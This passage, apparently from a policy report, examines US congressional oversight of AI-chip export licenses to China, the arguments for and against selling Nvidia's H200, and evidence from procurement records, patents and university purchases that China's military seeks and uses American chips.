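Warren and Meeks also wanted to see how the government was deciding on licenses. The Export Control Reform Act lets the senior member of either party on the responsible committees demand information that the Commerce Department collects in running the controls, including license applications. The two used this power on December 22, 2025, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). They asked for the H200 records by January 12 and for a briefing before BIS approved any license.

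They also made a legal argument. The act sets a policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, and the Justice Department had called the H200 integral to modern military applications. That description doesn't quite meet the act's standard, because a chip can be integral to modern weapons in general while one more shipment adds little to what a country already has.

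The first records arrived nearly two months late, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Warren Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*. By then BIS had approved the first license. Warren and Meeks said that reading the license had left them "more concerned than ever", but they couldn't say why, because the law forbids members to publish such details unless a committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest, and Republicans controlled both committees.

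On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Republican Brian Mast of Florida, gave details of the AI chips approved for sale to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) describes the records. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved 879,868, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. These four companies, which together account for 31% of the approved chips, were all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, and the committee said that every application rated the risk of diversion as low.

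These records support the critics' doubts about the screening better than anything Warren had published before. They don't show that the PLA got any chips. The Pentagon added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, and the records listed the chips as approved but not shipped as of May 11. Nvidia said it had made limited, legal shipments and had since stopped sending H200s to China.

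BIS had approved nearly four times as many chips for China as xAI had at Colossus in mid-2025. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the approvals looked selective, at about one chip in four, and called H200 shipments to China a rounding error beside the whole market. That may be true for Nvidia's investors, but Colossus is a better comparison for someone who worries about China's total computing power, as Moolenaar does.

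### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act came close to becoming law in 2025. Supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate passed its version of the NDAA on October 9 by 77 votes to 20, according to MeriTalk and the Senate Banking Committee. Not all 77 senators necessarily supported the chip measure, because the vote was on the whole bill.

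The House had passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act in September without the chip export measure, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had urged Republican senators to drop the measure, and Nvidia lobbied against it. Negotiators left it out of the final bill in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Trump announced the H200 sales five days after that report.

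Lawmakers then tried to restrict the licenses themselves. Meeks proposed to forbid licenses for advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Mast proposed to let the administration keep approving them but give Congress 30 days to block each one, according to Particle's *Democrats Challenge Trump’s Approval of Nvidia H200 Sales to China*. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks got into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026, includes a similar 30-day window. The table, based on Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, shows where the main bills stood in early December.

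| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defense bill |
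| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Same |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules | Same |

The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind about Blackwell chips, because BIS already presumes that it will deny licenses for them. The H200, the chip Warren asked Rudd about, could still be approved case by case. But the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports wouldn't undermine American supply, break the rules on users or help unauthorized parties gain remote access, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). This is a weaker form of the supply argument, because it relies on an official's certification instead of a public offer to American buyers.

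*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were still lobbying to remove or soften the measures in September. The politics shifted in November, when the license records came out and BIS tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips abroad. On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills. Faisal describes his approval as the last one the negotiators needed. At a hearing the same day, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act and asked how Huang could now say he supported it.

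Both chambers still had to pass the final defense bill, and Trump had to sign it. If the chip measures were dropped from it again, they would expire with the old Congress in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The sponsors would probably find it easier to get a vote in the new Congress, since Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and Warren and Meeks are in line to lead the committees that handle export controls. Several Republicans also support the bills, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If the measures did pass in December, the minimum 18-month ban on Blackwell sales could run out in mid-2028, while the new Congress was still sitting and Trump was still in office.

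## The case for selling the chips

Jensen Huang runs the company with the most to gain from selling AI chips to China, and he has argued for years that the sales would be good for the United States too. Some officials in the Trump administration accept part of his case, and so do some analysts outside the industry. Between them they make five arguments:

- China's military won't depend on American chips anyway.
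- Bans hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.
- Chinese developers who build on American chips stay tied to them.
- Sales revenue pays for American research.
- An older chip sold under license costs the United States little of its lead.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest, and two of them are hard to hold together.

### China's military

In the summer of 2025, Huang told CNN's Fareed Zakaria that Americans "don't have to worry about" the PLA using their chips, because the PLA could build up its forces without Nvidia or other American technology, according to The Dispatch. The usual reasoning is that no army would rely on a supplier that a hostile government could cut off at any time.

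Huang is right only if the PLA would manage with Chinese chips, or turn down American ones even where they were better. The risk of a cutoff is a good reason not to put a foreign part in a missile that factories must keep making for twenty years, but a weaker reason not to use American chips in a data center. Installed chips keep working even if Washington cuts off sales, and engineers can move a model trained on them to Chinese hardware. The PLA could therefore gain from Nvidia's chips without depending on the company.

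Sobolik, the article's author, answered Huang by citing news reports that the PLA had asked suppliers for the H20 and other Nvidia products. A defender of the sales can fairly reply that a few purchases don't amount to dependence, but would then be abandoning Huang's broader claim that there is nothing to worry about.

Senator Warren called the claim a lie at a Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026. She said Nvidia had sold China "nearly a million advanced chips", some of them to Chinese military companies, according to a transcription in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, from the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026). Her figure is close to the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved, which is not the same as the number Nvidia delivered.

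Milton Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he calls AI an information system, not a weapon. He accepts that it can play a part in weapons and intelligence work but says most of its uses are civilian. He also denies that faster chips let one country dominate the rest, and asks whether the huge American advantage in AI defeated Iran.

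Mueller's argument works against the view that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. It is weaker against Rudd's narrower claim, because a chip that made Chinese missiles somewhat more accurate would matter to an American crew even if it never decided a war. Mueller would need to show that the military gain is small compared with the cost of the controls. The Iran example can't show that, because the outcome of a whole conflict depends on much besides technology.

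### Huawei and the Chinese market

Huang's main argument is that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He said this on an earnings call in May 2025, where he also complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to US industry", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He repeated the point to House members on December 1, 2026, writing that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

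Supporters of selling the chips argue that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. Huawei spends the money on better chips, better software and more production, and its customers find and fix the faults in its products. In time, they argue, Huawei has products good enough to sell abroad, where it takes business from American companies it didn't have to compete with in China.

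The argument is weakest where it assumes that fewer orders for Huawei would mean fewer Huawei chips. Nvidia's sales in China would hurt Huawei if it is short of customers. But if it is short of factory capacity, it can already sell everything it makes, and Nvidia's chips would just add to China's total computing power. If Moolenaar is right to doubt Huawei's output, the shortage is probably in factory capacity.

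Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, raised a related objection in a January 2026 blog post, writing that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He expects this to take many years and thinks selling them chips only gives them a boost in the meantime. If he is right, China would be trying to build its own chip industry even without a ban.

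Mueller replies that the controls help China's government move companies off American chips by cutting them off from the best ones. China launched a $47 billion chip investment fund in May 2024, and its government has been telling companies not to buy from Nvidia, though many of them would have preferred American chips. But the 2024 fund was the third of its kind. China set up the first in 2014, eight years before the US limited AI chip sales to the whole country, so the controls can't have started the effort, though they may well have sped it up.

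The argument also depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips, which it mostly didn't do in 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Huang could plausibly say that American bans taught Beijing not to trust American suppliers. But in that case, permission to sell comes too late to restore that trust, unless Washington could somehow convince China that it won't change its mind again.

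Amodei and Huang both have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, and Mueller accuses a few big American companies of lobbying for export controls to protect themselves from foreign rivals.

### Ties to American technology

Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software. Moving to a Huawei chip means rewriting and retesting much of that code, and programmers who learned on one system would rather not learn another. So the longer Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the more work it takes to switch.

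Commerce Secretary Lutnick used this argument in July 2025 to defend H20 sales, saying on CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. AsiaOne quotes an interview in which Louis-Vincent Gave, who heads the financial firm Gavekal, compared the approach to a drug dealer's. Nvidia wants to "hook" China, he said, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them".

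Switching away from American chips must be expensive enough that Chinese companies keep buying them even when their government wants them to stop. The dependence must also benefit the United States, but each possible benefit has a problem. Power over China requires Washington to be willing to cut off the supply, and the more believable that threat is, the more reason China has to find another supplier. Having the world's developers share American tools requires no threat, but it gives Washington no power over China. Lutnick's word suggests the first benefit, while Huang usually talks about the second.

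Amodei replies, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." China's import limits support his view of the government, but they are weaker evidence about the companies. Reuters also reports that several large Chinese internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. These firms apparently still wanted Nvidia's chips despite years of official pressure to buy Chinese ones.

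This argument is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that the PLA won't rely on American chips because it could lose access to them. Chinese companies face the same risk, yet they are supposed to become more reliant. Both could be true, since a company that wants to release a product this year may care less about a future cutoff than an army does. But if the PLA gets its AI from those companies, as the critics expect, the reliance that Huang wants to encourage would extend to the military.

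### Money for research

Mueller thinks American chip, cloud and software companies can spend so much on innovation because they lead world markets, not because export controls protect them. Huang also attributes the American lead to commercial success. "I believe America is stronger when US companies compete — and win", he wrote in his December 1 statement, but he wants them to compete only within the limits that national security requires.

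A bigger market spreads the high upfront cost of designing a chip over more sales, but H200 sales to China have been modest. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Reuters. A full year at that rate would bring in less than $10 billion, far below the $50 billion market Huang described, and losing that revenue would be unlikely to make Nvidia cancel a research project.

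Supporters can reply that H200 sales under tight conditions are a poor test of how much revenue China could provide, and that free access to the Chinese market would bring in much more. That may be right, but it is an argument for selling far more than the administration has allowed. It also assumes that Nvidia has chips to spare. If production is at capacity and other customers are waiting, a sale to China replaces another sale and adds little revenue. The revenue argument is therefore weaker to the extent that critics are right about Chinese orders crowding out American buyers.

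The government also gets money. If it charged its 25% tariff on the full $2.4 billion, it collected about $600 million for the quarter. Sobolik had already dismissed the government's share of H20 sales as trivial compared with the computing power China would gain.

### An older chip, under license

The administration's case for selling the H200 rests mostly on the chip's age. When Trump announced the sales in December 2025, he said that they would support American jobs and manufacturing, that American customers were already moving on to Blackwell chips, and that the deal included neither Blackwell nor the generation after it. Kessler's point that controls should change with the technology fits this reasoning, as does the White House's reported belief that Huawei was catching up.

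This is the most careful of the five arguments because it doesn't depend on trusting China's military or predicting what Beijing will do. Its premise is that the sales carry some risk, but not much. The argument also gets stronger each year if the limit stays where it is, since American companies keep buying better chips.

But a chip's age is a poor guide to its value. Lutnick had called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and Huang had told Trump it was obsolete. Sobolik replied that it was Nvidia's best chip for inference and outperformed anything made in China. The H200 is more powerful than the H20.

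The number of chips matters too. If all 879,868 chips that BIS approved were H200s, they would have the processing performance of about 230,000 B300s by the government's scoring system, or about 350,000 when both chips calculate with 8-bit numbers. They would add a lot of computing power to a country that is short of it. The administration's best answer is that the approved number is only a maximum, and that the license conditions let officials stop shipments if something goes wrong. The case for selling the chips succeeds only if officials keep the total small as well as the chips old, and know who is using them.

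Diplomacy may also have been a reason for the sales. Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Reuters says Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement. If the sales were meant as a concession to China, it is odd that China then blocked most of the imports.

### Disagreements among the sellers

Nvidia wants to sell more than the administration permits. Huang testified under oath on December 1, 2026, that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The administration had refused to allow sales of a Blackwell chip to China a year earlier, and it still applied a presumption of denial to license applications for such sales.

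The gap follows from their different reasons for selling. If the aim is to compete with Huawei, Nvidia should offer China a chip that beats Huawei's and keep improving it as Huawei's chips improve. The argument that the H200 is too old to do much harm counts against selling Blackwell, which is newer. Under Kessler's principle that controls should follow technology, the two positions could converge once Blackwell is old too.

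Administration officials have also disagreed with each other and sometimes contradicted themselves. In June 2025 Lutnick boasted on CNBC that the Chinese had asked for America's best chips 20 or 30 times, and that "we always say no". Trump confirmed the H20 deal that August. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking machines were crucial to the American lead. AsiaOne counts him among the supporters of tighter controls, but he didn't oppose H200 sales in that remark. The US could sensibly sell China some chips while refusing it the machines to make its own, so that American products meet the demand and Huawei struggles to expand. Amodei wants to withhold both the chips and the machines.

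The quarrel became public in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Lutnick of failing to stop China from getting Nvidia's most advanced chips (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). This was a complaint about enforcement, since a person can support licensed H200 sales and still be angry that other chips reached China without a license.

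In July, the Senate questioned Abby Warren, Trump's nominee for assistant secretary for export administration at BIS. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, suggested that looser chip rules could speed up China's AI. Warren said she would go back to the Export Control Reform Act, under which the government should impose controls where there are "significant national security concerns" and also consider the economic effects. She understood that strong controls were already in place but said that officials had to keep them up to date, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

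Her answer was milder than that headline. Her test doesn't settle whether to sell the H200, because every argument for selling it could count as an economic effect and every argument against as a security concern, and she didn't rank the two. When Jack Reed asked about reports that Chinese-owned companies had used a loophole to import advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, she said she was "not aware of any such loophole" and promised to review the rules. Like Rudd five months earlier, she neither defended nor criticized the president's policy.

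### Nvidia's position during 2026

In April 2026 Huang was still arguing for chip sales to China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a disservice to our country" for American industry to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By August Nvidia was telling investors that the Chinese government had restricted its H200 sales.

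Huang resigned in November after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer that US officials were investigating for smuggling chips to China. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. She didn't explain why, or say whether the halt was permanent. Possible reasons include Beijing's import limits, the scandal and new US export rules issued the day before. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

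The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and his tone had changed by the time he appeared before the Senate on December 3. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) still held that the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". But he added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, and that the government sets policy while Nvidia complies. He also wrote that China, "along with every other global power", wants the most sophisticated AI chips, which is close to the first half of what Rudd told Warren. Huang did not mention weapons or repeat his claim that Americans needn't worry about China's military.

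At the hearing he also admitted for the first time in public that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, read Huang his 2025 remark about shielding Chinese chipmakers and accused him of selling out the country to keep Nvidia's stock price high. Huang's motives are a reason to check his facts, but they don't make his arguments wrong, and Mueller makes several of the same ones. Huang did not say in his written statement to the Senate whether Nvidia would resume shipping the H200 to China.

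## Whether China's military seeks and uses American chips

China's military has asked for American AI chips by name hundreds of times in purchasing documents it publishes. The first half of Rudd's statement, that China is seeking advanced AI chips, therefore holds up well, even with the word "American" that Warren's office added. There is less evidence that suppliers delivered the chips, though it is good in a few cases, and very little public evidence connects a particular chip with a weapon in service.

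### What a purchasing record can prove

The PLA buys a good deal of its equipment openly. A unit publishes a tender, or request for proposals, that describes what it wants and often what for. Companies bid, and the unit publishes an award notice with the winner and the price. Researchers outside China collect these documents and search them for the names of chips.

In May 2025, for example, a PLA research laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for modeling infrared and electromagnetic characteristics, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Such models can help predict how an object will look to a heat sensor or a radar. The tender is evidence only that the laboratory wanted the chips and thought somebody might be able to supply them. Before the chips could improve a weapon, a supplier had to obtain and deliver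 a product that the United States had restricted since 2022, the laboratory had to produce something useful with it, weapons designers had to adopt that work, and a factory had to build the result.

An award is better evidence, because a named company has agreed to provide the goods at a price. Chinese law also requires public purchasing agencies to check that a supplier can fill the order before they announce a winner (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). But the winner can still fail to find the chips or send something else.

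The number of public procurement documents is a poor measure of how many chips the PLA buys. A unit may republish a failed tender in another form, so a shortage caused by US controls could raise the number of requests. Other purchases never appear in public records. An early study of the subject, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, used public PLA contracts from 2020. The researchers narrowed these to 323 contracts, of which 24 mentioned advanced chips and only 11 gave a quantity, according to fifotech's *AMD, Nvidia, Intel's advanced chips easily available to Chinese army, warns report*. Over the same months, the PLA awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts that the researchers couldn't search.

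A unit can also buy a finished AI system without specifying the chips inside it. CSET found 1,560 winning organizations in 2,857 award notices for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. Any of them could have used Nvidia chips to build or run what it sold, and a search of the notices for chip names would miss that use.

### Requests for Nvidia chips by name

In June 2026, WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, published the largest study of these documents, covering more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 through 2025. More than 540 of them specified a chip by model, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

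The A100 has the highest count, but the H100 requests are better evidence that China's military seeks restricted chips. Nvidia had sold the A100 for about two years before the US restricted it, so some of the 177 requests may date from a time when any civilian company in China could buy one. Even after that, a reseller could have filled an order from old stock. The H100 was just coming onto the market when the US restricted it in 2022, which left almost no time for legal stocks to build up in China. To fill a military unit's request for an H100, somebody would nearly always have had to get around the controls.

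CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the three years before April 2026 and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware. *China's Military AI Wish List*, an earlier CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, looked at thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 to find out what the PLA wanted AI to do. It found projects in every domain of warfare, including systems to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources.

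The table lists some of the most specific requests. Details also came from The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), which covers WireScreen's study, and Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, a secondhand account of requests on a PLA purchasing website.

| Date | Buyer | Hardware requested | Stated use | Source |
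|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing | 4 servers with A100s | Running hashcat, a password-cracking program | The New York Times |
| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, with access to V100s or A100s | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | Infrared and electromagnetic modeling, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models | McFaul and Bresnick |
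| July 2025 | PLA | A server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | PLA, in three requests | At least 8 H20s | Running DeepSeek's R1 model | Neowin |
| Not given | PLA | 4 RTX 6000 graphics cards | Support for "intelligent decision-making" | Neowin |
| Not given | PLA | A Jetson computing module | A 33-pound robot dog, in a pilot project | Neowin |

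Only the robot dog would carry its chip into the field. The other machines would run in a server room, doing work that might or might not lead to a weapon. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, bought more American AI technology than any other service branch in WireScreen's records. Some of its work may itself count as a weapon, since hashcat can help an attacker break into an account.

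The PLA's requests are for small numbers of chips, but none of the jobs in the table involves training a leading model or serving the public, the uses that require very large clusters. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested, and called the idea of a Chinese military relying on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly". His figure applies to those larger uses. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At 8 bits each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, which is too much for one chip but fits into eight H20s. Password guessing is even easier to do on a small scale because each guess is independent, so a single server can start working through them.

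Nvidia has also described the PLA's supply as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", in a statement to The Wire China for *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. That figure is too low to describe what the PLA has asked for. A server of the kind in the January 2024 tender commonly holds eight chips, so this tender and the request for 16 H100s could total 48 chips. The largest contract that WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster of 474 machines at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main science university. WireScreen's announcement doesn't include a chip count for this cluster. It would have almost 3,800 AI chips if each machine held eight, but machines in such clusters often have fewer or none.

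According to Neowin, some of the tenders for H100s required the supplier to deliver the chips in their original packaging and install them on site, so "second-hand" doesn't describe all the requests either.

Still, the PLA is a small customer by the standards of the Chinese AI industry. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. Even the NUDT cluster, the largest military contract in WireScreen's study, would be less than 2% of that total.

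The PLA also wants Chinese chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that studies China, analyzed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and found that the military was turning more often to contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's. McFaul and Bresnick likewise found that many tenders required domestic technology.

Such requirements are less reliable than they look. WireScreen found that units often tried to put Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase would appear domestic. Some contractors do use Huawei chips, but a researcher who knows only the server's brand can't tell which ones. The PLA is most likely moving toward Chinese chips where it can and still asking for Nvidia's where it finds them better or easier to use.

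### Whether suppliers delivered the chips

WireScreen claims in its announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. The Times, however, reports that some records contain a supplier's agreement to deliver on the military's terms, but that none documents the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study, nonetheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

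"Irrefutably" is too strong because the records stop at the award, but Costello's conclusion is probably right. WireScreen traced 374 supplier firms, and PLA units kept requesting the same few chips from such firms for years. If the suppliers had almost never delivered, the units would have had good reason to stop asking or switch to something else. Some requests did fail. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force, had to republish some of its requests after the 2022 and 2023 controls because nobody had completed them. Such failures make it more likely that the tenders were real attempts to buy, but they also show that not every tender led to a purchase.

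In 2022 Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a contract worth 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) to supply data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. In 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy after finding that it had acquired American goods to support the PLA's modernization, according to The Wire China. That finding doesn't establish that Sitonholy filled the 2022 order. Nvidia said it had done no business with the company for several years.

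The Wire China compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with WireScreen's database of government purchases. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The buyers included a PLA unit, subsidiaries of three large arms companies and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry.

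The match shows that companies with access to Nvidia's products also sold to the military, but not that they sold it those products. In some of the tenders, the buyer explicitly requested Nvidia chips or chips with the same specifications, but most of the records did not indicate how the buyer would use the goods. Shanghai Pusai Electronics, a partner with 13 employees, won an order for one $12,500 computer workstation from a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, but the workstation may have had no Nvidia parts. Shandong Yiran, a partner that supplied a naval aviation university, told The Wire China that its deals had included no Nvidia products.

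A few of those sales could also have been legal. Companies in China may sell some of Nvidia's weaker products to blacklisted universities if those products come from factories outside the United States and contain few controlled parts. Nvidia said that any company could join its partner network and that joining didn't mean a company received products.

### The H200 at military-linked universities

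The best evidence of completed purchases comes from universities. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. On October 21, 2026, the university recorded buying two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to Baptista. The seller was a little-known local company.

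The chips went to the university's management school, which makes a weapons project unlikely, though another department could borrow them. Two other contracts look more relevant. In January the cybersecurity school rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months to adapt and further train AI models. Each server cost about 441,000 yuan to rent, roughly what the management school paid for a single chip. In April another institute at the university paid to use at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations to design aircraft and missiles, as well as bridges and pumps.

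The January rentals can't have involved chips that BIS had licensed for China, because Nvidia didn't receive its first license until February. Either somebody had already brought the H200s into China without permission, or the servers were in another country and the school used them over a network. The records don't show which. The school could run the same programs either way, so it makes little difference to what the military gets from American chips.

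Other universities and institutes also sought the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* traces their efforts to June 2025, six months before Trump announced the H200 sales, and describes many of the quantities as relatively small. Bloomberg counted at least seven universities that worked directly with the PLA, according to an interview on its television channel. Reuters separately found a tender for eight H200s from the PLA Air Force Medical University. Unlike Northwestern Polytechnical, that university is part of the armed forces, but it may well have wanted the chips for medicine.

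Reuters also found that in 2025 and 2026 four universities, two of them known for military research, had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. One was the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles, satellites and robots, according to 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

In other cases it isn't even clear that the product was restricted. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which the US blacklisted in 2021, awarded a $22,000 contract for "one batch" of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The ordinary RTX 5090 needs a license for sale to China, but Nvidia makes a special version for the Chinese market, and the notice doesn't specify which version the center bought. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products*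 (2026) notes that the blacklisting should have ruled out both.

A university's chip purchase is stronger evidence of military demand if the university does a lot of military work. At Northwestern Polytechnical, 26% of the graduates who found jobs in 2019 went to Chinese arms companies, a very high share for a university, though about three-quarters went elsewhere. A Beihang graduate told The Wire China that the university certainly had military contracts but that they were a small part of its work, and compared it to American universities with Pentagon funding.

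Some lists of suspicious purchases include ones with a weaker connection to the military. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, includes a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The purchase may have broken US export rules, but it is weak evidence that China seeks American chips for weapons.

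### Patents and research papers

Patents and papers can reveal some chip use that purchasing records miss, because a researcher who describes an experiment on an A100 presumably had access to one. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records on China's military use of AI. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at NUDT and the Seven Sons referred to Nvidia's A100. The same institutions filed 15 AI-related patent applications that cited Huawei's Ascend chips.

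One of the most direct examples came from the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering, which trains officers for the branch that operates China's land-based missiles. In June 2025 it applied for a patent on a system that could help to aim weapons by detecting targets in images taken from a distance, such as satellite pictures. According to the application, the researchers trained the system's model on American A100 chips.

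But the researchers could have got those A100s legally, or at least before the country-wide controls. A university could have bought a server in 2021, used it for several years and applied for a patent in 2025. The documents don't give purchase dates, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the institutions had stockpiled chips before the controls began. Rizzo, the Nvidia spokesman, used this point to defend the company, telling Reuters that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new".

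The age of the chips also affects the comparison with Huawei. Researchers who learned Nvidia's software before 2022 had reasons to keep using machines they already owned, so the 35 to 15 ratio partly reflects what they could buy several years earlier and is weak evidence of what the PLA would choose for a new project today. A count of H100s or H200s in patents filed from 2026 on would be more useful, because owners are very unlikely to have bought those chips before the controls.

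A patent doesn't prove that anybody has built the invention or issued it to troops. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products it found existed. The company Landship Information Technology advertised a system that finds targets in satellite images and coordinates with radars and aircraft, but it was built on Huawei chips. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-powered system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but Reuters couldn't verify this claim.

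A Chinese officer's remark may be better evidence of demand than any single patent. Senior Col. Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". If the PLA had no use for American chips, restricting them would not have affected its research. Zhu had little reason to exaggerate the damage and may have wanted to play it down.

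McFaul thinks the PLA would gain from better access to the chips, but he has been cautious about how far it has got. "It's early days", he told a Bloomberg columnist in an article that the Taipei Times carried, adding that the military would first have to work through possible cybersecurity risks. Huang gives a similar reason for thinking that the PLA will stay away from American chips, but McFaul treats these risks as an obstacle that the PLA could overcome.

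### DeepSeek and the PLA

The PLA can also benefit from American chips indirectly, by using a model that a Chinese company trained on them. In January 2026, the House Select Committee on China alleged that this had happened with DeepSeek, the startup whose cheap and capable models had surprised American competitors a year earlier.

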